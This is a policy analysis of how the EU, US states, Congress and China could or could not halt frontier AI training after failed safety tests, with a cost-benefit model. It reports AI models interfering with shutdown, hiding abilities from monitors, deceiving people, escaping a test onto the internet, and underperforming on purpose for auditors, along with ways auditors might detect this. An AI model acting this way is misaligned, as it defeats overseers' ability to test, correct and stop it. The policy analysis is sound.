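No law required the companies that paused training in 2026 to do so. The closest thing to a stop-if-fails rule is the European Union's voluntary code, under which each company judges its own results. Most other laws and bills take effect when a company releases a model, and a few apply to internal use or to a service that is already running. The clearest attempt in the US Congress to stop training is Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, which would halt advanced development whether or not a model had failed a test.

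### Why release is the usual trigger

Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules, two state laws and a federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They trace the focus on release to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger comes from customers using it. A sale is also a convenient trigger because it happens publicly and at a definite time.

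They identify three gaps in how these rules treat models that stay inside the company. The first gap is in scope. A law that exempts research but covers use has to separate the two, and using a model to help build its successor is both. The company can call the work research even if it relies on the results.

The second gap is that companies assess a model at fixed points, but an internal model may change every day. Under most of these rules, the company decides which changes are large enough to report, so it can dismiss many small changes one at a time even if together they make the model much more capable. Training is the extreme case because its purpose is to change the model.

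The third gap is information. A regulator needs to know how much computation a company used, or what its model can do, to tell whether the law applies. But often it can't demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Once a model is released, customers and researchers supply some of them.

The first two gaps are at least as wide for training as for internal use. The third may be narrower, because a government can detect a large training run from outside more easily than it can detect internal use. Lack of information is therefore a weaker excuse for leaving training out of a law than for leaving out internal use.

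Kwon and Casper suggest basing the trigger on what a model does, such as whether the company depends on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Alternatively, a law could apply once a model has used a set amount of computing power in operation. The first trigger is more closely tied to the danger but relies on the company's description. The second is easier for a regulator to check, but it will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Legislators face the same choice between capability and compute thresholds for training.

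### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear about a training run before it ends, but the developer doesn't need permission to continue.

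The Act covers developers that place these models on the EU market, which in practice means release. Whether it also covers internal use is less certain. Kwon and Casper make a case that it does, based on two passages. The Act covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Most useful internal models have tools and connections that make them part of such a system. The recital also exempts some purely internal uses, but provides that the relevant duties should always apply to models with systemic risk.

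This seems the better reading, but recitals only guide interpretation, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that important boundaries are untested. The argument also depends on the company using the model within the EU. If an American company used a model only in California, the Commission would struggle to apply the Act before the company released the model in Europe.

The Act is harder to apply to training because it excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. A separate exemption covers systems built solely for scientific research, and Kwon and Casper argue that a company can't use it for a model that speeds up commercial development. Their argument supports applying the Act to a model the company already uses internally, but a half-trained checkpoint that nobody uses looks much more like the ordinary development that the Act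 excludes.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also require developers to comply with their duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

None of these powers explicitly includes halting a training run. The Commission might use its power to demand risk reduction if a company kept training a model already on sale and the new training was making it more dangerous, but the company would probably challenge that in court. A recall cannot apply to a model that was never on the market.

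### A stopping rule that the company applies to itself

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU published in July 2025, covers development as well as release. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under Measure 4.2 of its safety and security chapter, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding.

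A signatory whose model failed on day 50 of the hypothetical 100-day run could not simply keep training to day 100 if the failure made the risk unacceptable. This is in effect a stop-if-fails rule, and the part about foreseeable risk could require a company to act before the failure. But the requirement to halt the run follows only from the measure's general wording. The specific steps it lists are to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

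The company makes the judgement, using risk tiers and acceptance criteria that it sets itself under Measure 4.1. Kwon and Casper warn that a company might describe its internal environment as less risky and so apply weaker safeguards there.

Regulators may also find out too late. A signatory must give them a detailed report, with test results, when it places a model on the market. Until then, regulators mostly have the company's safety framework, a high-level description of its processes. If a company wrongly continued after day 50, it might not have to explain itself until release, or ever if it kept the model in-house. The main exception is serious incidents, such as major cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report at any point in a model's life. Regulators could therefore learn of an attack like the one on Hugging Face even if the model responsible was never meant for customers.

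Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but can show that it does in another way. The Code has no fines of its own, so to fine a company that broke its promise, the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached the Act.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper find the two laws' provisions on internal use nearly identical. Neither law gives an official the power to halt training or requires approval for release.

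Instead, both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In California a large developer is one with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and RL as well as pretraining. The framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, the company must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of those risks.

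Both laws also require the company to review its risk assessments when it decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours they use it or how far the company relies on its work. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, and a company in that position could plausibly call those weeks either extensive use or testing. Even if the duty applies, the company only has to review its own assessments, and nobody outside it has to agree with the result.

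The two laws differ mainly in how the state learns about problems.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Before developing, releasing or operating a model in the state; renewed every two years |
| Reporting a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Reporting an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
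| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for staff who handle these risks | No |

New York's registration duty is the only item here that applies before development. From it, the state learns which companies to watch but not which models they have. California's whistleblower rules may be more useful for detecting a dangerous training run, because an employee could report a bad test result that the company left out of its summary. Kwon and Casper point out that officials receive only summaries, not the underlying test data, and cannot check them independently.

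Both laws could still affect training indirectly. A developer in California must comply with its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework contained a promise to stop training after a failed test, breaking it would be illegal. But $1 million is a tenth of the invented run's daily cost. The developer could also rewrite the promise, as long as it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after the law took effect. Because the law penalises developers for breaking such promises but doesn't require them to make any, it gives them some reason to promise less.

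New York's penalties are slightly higher, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Legislators dropped that ban in negotiations with the governor.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September to speed up a state law that calls for independent oversight of AI companies, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

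### The shutdown duty that California rejected

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied before training began. A developer planning a training run of more than 10^26 operations and costing more than $100 million would first have needed adequate cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to promptly carry out a full shutdown, which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under the developer's control.

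The bill would have required developers to be able to stop, but it set no test of its own that would force them to. Each developer's protocol would have had to describe the conditions for a shutdown, but the developer would have chosen those conditions. If a developer had promised to halt after a failed test, the bill would have held it to that promise.

The bill's actual prohibition was a broad deployment ban. If a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, the developer could not release it or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The developer could therefore have kept training a model it was forbidden to deploy. The most harmful violations carried a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for repeat violations. For a training run with $1 billion in computing costs, a first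 penalty could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum for one violation of SB 53.

Newsom objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He did not single out the shutdown duty.

### What the federal government can already do

For a little over a year, the federal government had a rule that reached training. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required companies to report planned and current training runs above 10^26 operations, along with the results of safety tests. The order didn't let officials stop a run, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 executive order relies on voluntary testing and gives officials no power over a company that declines.

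The government has some power over models already in service. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

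The case shows that officials can quickly interrupt a leading company's service without any new AI law. But export controls are a poor substitute for a halt to training, because they restrict who may have access to a technology, so American staff could keep training the model. A similar order might still disrupt research if it covered employees, because frontier companies employ many foreign nationals.

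### Bills that would block a release

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, is the clearest example of a bill that targets dangers inside the company but is enforced at release. The Department of Energy would test the most advanced models for dangers such as scheming and escape from human control. A company would have to supply code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy a model without complying. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) puts the fines at $1 million a day or more.

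The bill defines "deploy" as releasing a model or giving access to it outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that the bill therefore has no way to enforce its rules against a model that stays inside the company. This may be slightly too strong, since a company that refused a request for its weights would also be breaking the law. But the department would first have to know the model existed, and a company could use a powerful model internally for years without being noticed. Even if the department found a half-trained model alarming, the bill's ban on deployment would not stop the company from continuing to train it.

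Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act, from July 2026, has a similar limit because its duty is tied to public release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) describes a duty to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before the model enters interstate or foreign commerce. Fines would start at $100,000 for each day a non-compliant model remained available. The bill's text (U.S. Congress, 2026) defines a frontier model by its performance at dangerous tasks, including what it could do after modification, which is a better definition than one based only on compute. But the government would see the model only after training had made it dangerous. The agency would also hold complete weights from several companies, which adds a risk of theft.

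The most politically important proposal has no published text. Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (the Commerce Committee chair) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) have been negotiating it. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says the draft would create a duty of care, requiring companies to aim to prevent catastrophic risks when designing their products. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

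A duty of care could influence training, because companies make many of their design choices during it. If a court later found it unreasonable to continue training after a failed test, other companies would have a reason to stop. But such a ruling would take years, and the court would probably need a harm to consider. The power described so far to block a model directly covers only release.

The draft would also override state AI laws, so it could remove California's and New York's rules on internal use without replacing them. In September, a coalition of 20 organisations asked senators to avoid this outcome. In a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the coalition called for mandatory independent evaluation before both internal and external deployment, and for Congress to let states go further. It did not ask for a power to halt training,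 although the signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

Representative Jay Obernolte's House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), has a stated purpose of overseeing both the development and the deployment of frontier AI. Its full title lists transparency, independent evaluation and reporting as its tools. The government could learn of a dangerous training run through these, but they would not by themselves stop it.

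### A shutdown order after an incident

Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on 23 July with a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran. It would require companies to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off users and shut the model down. After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to do any of these things.

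The bill covers companies that offer AI to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. A company with no outside customers would not be covered. But the sales requirement seems to apply to the company rather than to each of its models, so an expensive internal model at OpenAI or Anthropic might well be covered.

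The list of serious incidents includes a model interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor, or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, even if no damage results. It also includes unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

These triggers are sensible, but they apply only outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began during a structured test. The government could argue that the test no longer qualified once the models reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". The posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, which may explain why the sponsors didn't address tests that go wrong.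 Legislators could fix this by exempting only behaviour that stays inside the test environment.

The bill doesn't mention training. An order could require "action proportionate to" the incident, and the listed actions are only examples, so a determined official might try to include a training halt. An order to stop inference would soon stall reinforcement learning, but not pretraining. Because an order depends on an incident, a failed test on day 50 wouldn't justify issuing one.

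Other parts of the bill would be useful in a stop-if-fails law. A company under an order would have to preserve the weights and records, and the government would have to verify compliance through audits, inspections or similar means. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the appeal would fail automatically, and the company could go to a federal appeals court. The fine for disobeying an order would be up to $20 million a day, twice the daily cost of the invented run, so it would be expensive to pay the fine and keep training. Fines for other violations would be up to $2 million a day.

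In September, Republican Senator John Kennedy planned a similar bill that would require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

### Sanders's ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill on 23 September. According to a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process in place.

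The pause resembles the Future of Life Institute's proposal more than a stop-if-fails rule, but it would last until the department was ready rather than for a fixed period.

Afterwards, companies would submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). So even in the strictest bill, final approval comes at release. But the department would also monitor frontier models at every stage for dangerous capabilities and supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. This is the part of the bill closest to a stop-if-fails rule, although the summary doesn't specify whether training would have to stop while those abilities were removed.

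The permanent ban defines "superintelligence" more broadly than most people do. It would cover any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability, and a system that only matches people would usually count as artificial general intelligence. A regulator could plausibly decide that today's best models already meet the ban's definition. Casar also described a ban on systems with "precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans. Under that ban, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company withheld for deception, might have been illegal to develop as well as to release.

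The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, whereas Lieu's bill would preserve the weights. Destruction makes sense if the main fear is that someone will eventually run the model, but the department would have difficulty proving that no copy remained.

The penalties are by far the harshest of any proposal here. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolution. Sanders's office compares them to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They make the vague definition more worrying, because an engineer could go to prison over a disagreement about whether a model matches human ability.

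Sanders presents the bill partly as a way to hold companies to their own promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause, and said none had taken meaningful steps to honour them. This claim was unfair to OpenAI, which had announced a two-week training halt 16 days earlier, but it described Anthropic more accurately, since Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge.

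### How far the bills have got

Congress has moved slowly even though several industry leaders asked for rules. Stanciuc reported in mid-September that it had no timetable for a vote on the Kennedy, Sanders or Hawley bills. That week, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Cappelletti considered Sanders's bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although current employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it.

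The Senate negotiations had the best chance because the majority leader was taking part, but they had stalled by 29 September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session after the November election. As of early December, none of these proposals appears to have become law. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

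### China

China's main rules on generative AI, the interim measures of 2023, regulate training through its data. They require developers to use lawfully obtained data, respect intellectual property and get consent for personal information. A technical standard adds that a developer should reject a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. This is a kind of stop-if-fails test, but it applies to the data and mostly concerns content, including political content. It wouldn't detect a model that had learned to break into networks from legal text.

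China's generative AI measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and explicitly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering such services. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must file details of the algorithms with the authorities. Officials can suspend a service that breaks the rules. So China's main rules, like most Western ones, leave a company free to finish training a dangerous model and use it internally.

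### The instruments compared

In this table, "own promises" means that the law holds a company to whatever its published safety framework contains.

| Instrument | Training | Internal use | Release | Continued service | Who decides | Maximum penalty, unless stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No express power | Untested | Yes | Yes | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
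| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | Own promises | Own promises | Own promises | Own promises | The company; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Own promises | Own promises | Own promises | Own promises | The company; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million |
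| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Ability to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company; the attorney general enforces | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% |
| US export controls | No | Possibly, for foreign staff | To foreign nationals | To foreign nationals | Commerce Department | 20 years in prison, plus fines |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act (bill) | No | No | Yes | Probably | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day |
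| Secure A.I. Development Act (bill) | No | No | 21 days' notice | Through fines | The National Security Agency receives the weights | At least $100,000 a day |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | None reported | None reported | Yes | None reported | The government, subject to the courts | Unpublished |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Not mentioned | Probably, after an incident | After an incident | After an incident | Homeland Security secretary | $20 million a day |
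| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Yes | Yes, for superintelligence | Yes | Yes, for superintelligence | A new federal department | 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" |
| China's 2023 interim measures | Data rules only | No | Yes | Yes | Chinese regulators | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

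## When is halting a run worth what it costs?

A legislature that wants to act on failed tests can ban release instead of halting training, so a halt should be compared with a release ban, not with having no rule. The ban already stops the developer from selling a model that failed, so lost sales aren't an extra loss from halting. Under a halt, the developer also loses whatever it would have learned by finishing the run and the work the finished model would have done inside the company, but it saves the computing that the rest of the run would have used.

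### A break-even calculation

In the hypothetical 100-day run, halting on day 50 saves $500 million. Suppose the finished model would have been worth $2 billion to its developer in-house, mostly by speeding up engineering and research. Halting for good would then cost a net $1.5 billion. All these figures are invented, so the calculation shows which inputs matter but not what a real halt would cost.

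The benefit counted here is a smaller chance of theft. With the error rates assumed earlier, 47% of the models that fail are dangerous. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance each year of stealing the stored weights, and that a theft no longer matters after three years because other developers have caught up. The chance of a theft in that time is about 14% (1 − 0.95³), so the chance that a failed model is both dangerous and stolen is about 6.7%. For halting to be worth $1.5 billion, the average theft of a dangerous model would have to cause more than about $22 billion in damage ($1.5 billion ÷ 0.067).

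SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024, counted damage of more than $500 million as a critical harm, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). On the invented figures, halting is worthwhile only if the model could do about 45 times that much damage. A model that could help someone start a pandemic would easily meet that threshold, but one that could only disrupt a few large companies might not.

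The answer changes a great deal with the inputs.

| Change to the starting figures | Halting pays if a theft would cost more than |
|---|---|
| None | $22 billion |
| The yearly chance of theft is 1% | $107 billion |
| The yearly chance of theft is 15% | $8 billion |
| A second test raises the dangerous share of failed models to 89% | $12 billion |
| Internal use is worth $10 billion | $142 billion |
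| Internal use is worth $500 million | Nothing, because halting is free |
| Finishing would also teach the developer lessons worth $1 billion | $37 billion |
| A stolen checkpoint would do half the damage of the finished model | $45 billion |

The last row matters because a halt leaves a checkpoint that someone could still steal. If the checkpoint would do 90% as much damage as the finished model, halting prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the break-even figure rises above $220 billion. Halting is therefore much more worthwhile when a model is starting to develop dangerous abilities than when it has already developed most of them.

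Counting misuse by insiders and harmful actions by the model itself, as well as theft, would lower the break-even figure. But the $2 billion is only what internal use is worth to the company. Outsiders also gain when a company publishes a proof or develops a drug with an unreleased model, and counting their gains would raise the break-even figure.

The calculation also assumes that training never resumes. If the $2 billion would have come in evenly over two years, a 30-day pause would lose only about $82 million of it. Leaving the chips idle for those 30 days would waste up to $300 million, so a company that can use them for other work avoids most of the cost of a short halt.

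If a ban also covers internal use, the developer has already lost the $2 billion. Halting then saves $500 million, and the main drawback is losing the chance to repair the model by training it further.

Figures are scarce, and OpenAI has not published what its 2026 pauses cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of models it released. Spending has since grown much larger. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $500 million would cover less than five days of it. For a company of that size, the compute saved by halting matters little, and the decision depends mostly on what the finished model would be worth in-house.

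### A finished model is hard to leave unused

The break-even calculation assumes that companies would obey both rules equally well. They may be less likely to obey a deployment ban, because it takes effect when breaking it is most profitable. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of the race to build AGI, explains that AI replaces wages, which employers pay as the work gets done, with a high fixed cost followed by almost free use.

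In the hypothetical run, the developer would have to spend $1 billion to get a model worth $2 billion in-house, so on day 0 it stands to gain $1 billion. By day 50 it needs to spend only another $500 million, so it stands to gain $1.5 billion by continuing. By day 100 it needs to spend nothing more and could gain the full $2 billion by using the model. The incentive to continue has doubled, even for executives who correctly ignore money they can't get back. Executives who feel they must justify the $1 billion to investors will be under even more pressure.

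Officials would probably feel this pressure too. A company can lobby more easily for a finished model than for one that doesn't exist yet, because it can show officials what the model does, perhaps by having it solve a problem in medicine, and ask why the public should go without it.

Halting a run doesn't completely remove the pressure. By Epoch AI's figures for 2024, OpenAI spent about $9 on experiments, unreleased models and other research computing for every $1 on a final run, so a developer has invested a lot before the run starts, though it can reuse much of what it learned in the next one. Companies can also resist the pressure to release a finished model, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. That was easier than accepting a lasting ban, because OpenAI had a replacement ready within weeks.

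### The incentive to pass the test

The prospect of a halt also tempts companies to weaken the test. Anthropic's old policy called for a pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the policy that replaced it, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. Karnofsky was defending a change he had pushed for, so he had a reason to stress the old policy's faults, but few companies would want to admit to such pressure.

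Karnofsky says the pressure arose because a pause would have badly hurt Anthropic with little visible benefit to the public. A law that bound every developer would make a halt more useful, but a company that failed the test would still lose its run. In the invented example, failing the day-50 test costs a developer $1.5 billion more under a stop-if-fails rule than under a ban on release. That extra cost gives the developer more reason to cheat on the test, although the rule also reduces the temptation to misuse a finished model.

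A company can avoid bad news without cheating if it doesn't look for problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers will have "quite perverse incentives" to avoid investigating and disclosing them. This would be especially harmful because the public learns most of what it knows about frontier models from their developers. A law can require tests for the dangers it lists, but researchers discover new ones through work that no one required. Regulators could treat a developer more leniently if it reports a danger that the required tests missed, for example by letting it propose a fix before they impose a halt.

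Deliberate cheating may be easier to deal with. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, suggests that companies might make their models underperform when auditors measure them. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this by fine-tuning the models and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs that it trained them to do badly. That requires deep access to the company. Without it, gaming is probably a more serious problem for a stop-if-fails rule than the temptation to use a finished model is for a ban. A company can weaken a test quietly, but using a forbidden model internally would involve many employees who might report it.

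Short, targeted halts would also reduce the temptation to cheat, because a developer that expects to resume in a month has much less reason to do so than one that expects to lose the whole run.

### False alarms

In the invented example, 53% of halts are mistakes. The break-even figure already includes the cost of these mistakes, but legislators may still object to a rule if most of the halts it triggers are mistaken.

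Real cases may also stay uncertain for a long time. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections because it could no longer make a strong enough case that one risk from its model was low. Karnofsky reports that more than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this gap the "grey zone". If a rule had halted training until someone settled the question, Anthropic could have lost most of a year without anyone learning whether the halt was justified.

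Critics often point to nuclear power as a warning. Inference Magazine blames vague principles such as being "precautionary" for British radiation rules that it considers 100 times too strict, and for power stations that take 25 years to build. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes the argument that such overregulation probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people kept breathing pollution that nuclear plants could have prevented. Caution can therefore also lead to deaths, which are harder to see than those in an accident.

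The best way to reduce false alarms is the second, more careful test described earlier. It cuts halts in 1,000 runs from 170 to 81, which saves about $134 billion at $1.5 billion per halt. It also misses 8 dangerous runs, which would lead to about 1.1 thefts at a 14% chance each. The second test is worthwhile unless each theft would cost more than about $117 billion. For the worst dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, a regulator might reasonably act on the first result and accept more false alarms.

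### Losing models that defenders need

A halt also prevents people from using a more capable model for good, including to protect against other models. Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* (2026) mentions Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave cybersecurity partners early use of Claude Mythos Preview, and a US government programme that gives 30 days of early access to new models. Both let defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers get the same abilities. If a stop-if-fails rule had halted such a model partway through training, defenders would have had only a weaker one.

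Defenders might not lose much from a halt, because a checkpoint that fails a hacking test is by definition good at hacking, and a regulator could let vetted defenders use it on guarded systems while further training stays halted. The objection that a halt hurts defenders is even weaker for biology. Fist and Khan point out that protecting people against a new virus is harder than patching software, so a more dangerous model helps defenders less.

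Safety researchers have a similar complaint, because the most capable models may be the best assistants for their work. The AI Futures Project argues that each month of slowdown improves safety more if it comes late, when AI can help more with alignment, than if it comes early. A simulation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a rough idea of how much the timing might matter. It covers 18 months of rapid progress and assumes that, without regulation, people have a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI in that period. The assumption comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and neither number is an estimate from data.

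In the simulation, developers pause for 12 months and move the computing power from capability research to safety research. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, pausing at the start is best and cuts the risk by 60 percentage points. In another version, stronger models make safety research up to three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes obsolete. The best time to pause is then a little over nine months in. But even with these assumptions, which favour waiting, pausing at that point cuts the risk by 48 points, compared with 45 for pausing immediately. A halt that comes early for the wrong reason may therefore set safety research back less than safety researchers fear, provided they get the freed computing power.

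### Who would run the tests?

To halt a run, a regulator has to judge a half-trained model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think governments have too few people who understand frontier models well enough to do that. They add that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training and may sometimes not be settled until training ends. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* similarly argues that the US government lacks the staff and technology to check compliance with a blanket ban on training. It also predicts an immediate court challenge, partly because the First Amendment may protect a company's right to train on data it obtained lawfully. A rule that stops one run after evidence of danger would probably be easier to defend than a general moratorium, but companies would challenge it too.

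The obvious American candidate for the job is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), want Congress to give it at least $84 million a year, and their think tank, the Institute for Progress, has proposed 184 staff. That budget is less than Anthropic now spends on computing in a day. Hiring is a bigger obstacle than money, because the regulator would compete for specialists with the companies it supervises.

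The effect of a deadline also depends on how well staffed the regulator is. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed framework in which CAISI must test each model before release, but the developer may go ahead if CAISI doesn't finish in time. A slow regulator would approve models by default. Keeping a run halted until the regulator replies would instead make the developer pay for the government's delays. A legislature could compromise by letting the run resume after a fixed period only if an independent auditor agrees.

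Much of this objection applies equally to a deployment ban, which also needs someone competent to design tests and interpret the results. But a stop-if-fails rule also requires officials to interpret results from an unfinished model within days and supervise its repair. A government without staff who can do this would do better to start with a deployment ban and add the power to halt training once it can use that power well.

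### A jump when training resumes

During a long pause, companies could accumulate chips and better methods. Researchers call this stored-up potential an overhang. AI capabilities might jump when training resumed, giving everyone less time to react than if progress had been steady.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if someone had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been only slightly weaker, computing power drives progress, and a company with a large stock of new chips could jump ahead after a pause. If it would have been far weaker, progress also depends on techniques that take developers years to work out, and the jump would be smaller unless they kept improving those techniques during the pause. Nobody has run the experiment, and AI Impacts doubts that a great historical comparison exists.

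The objection is weak against a short halt to one run. Even if a company's computing power quadruples every year, it grows by only about 12% in 30 days, and the company can use its chips for other work during the halt. The objection is much stronger against a pause that lasts a year or covers the whole industry.

In one version of the simulation in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, safety researchers learn nothing during a 12-month pause, so its only effect is that developers resume with more computing power and progress faster. A pause at the start still lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, because developers then spend less time with each dangerous model. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model developers have by then is already dangerous. These results assume that a leap in ability is no more dangerous when it happens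 quickly, which people who worry about overhang deny.

A regulator could reduce the danger by limiting a developer's pace after a halt. In the simulation, a developer that waits a year has four times as much computing power, so it can follow its original schedule with an eighth of that power instead of half. The regulator could let the developer resume only if it keeps to that schedule and uses some of the spare capacity for safety.

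### Would a narrower rule do the same job?

Mandatory security is the most direct alternative to halting, because it makes theft less likely whether or not training continues. In the invented example, cutting the yearly chance of theft from 5% to 1% would reduce the chance that a thief gets a dangerous model from 6.7% to 1.4%. If such a theft would cost $22 billion, this reduction is worth about $1.2 billion, and the developer could still finish the model and use it. When security costs less than that, it is a better way to address theft than halting.

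Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves may not be available in time. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching, within two years, abilities that would require such security under the old policy. He saw no plausible way to build it that quickly without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. A law that demanded it immediately would therefore in effect halt training. He also worried that concentrating on model weights had led Anthropic to neglect ordinary security work that protects against many kinds of attack. Security against outsiders also doesn't stop a model from acting harmfully in the company's own systems.

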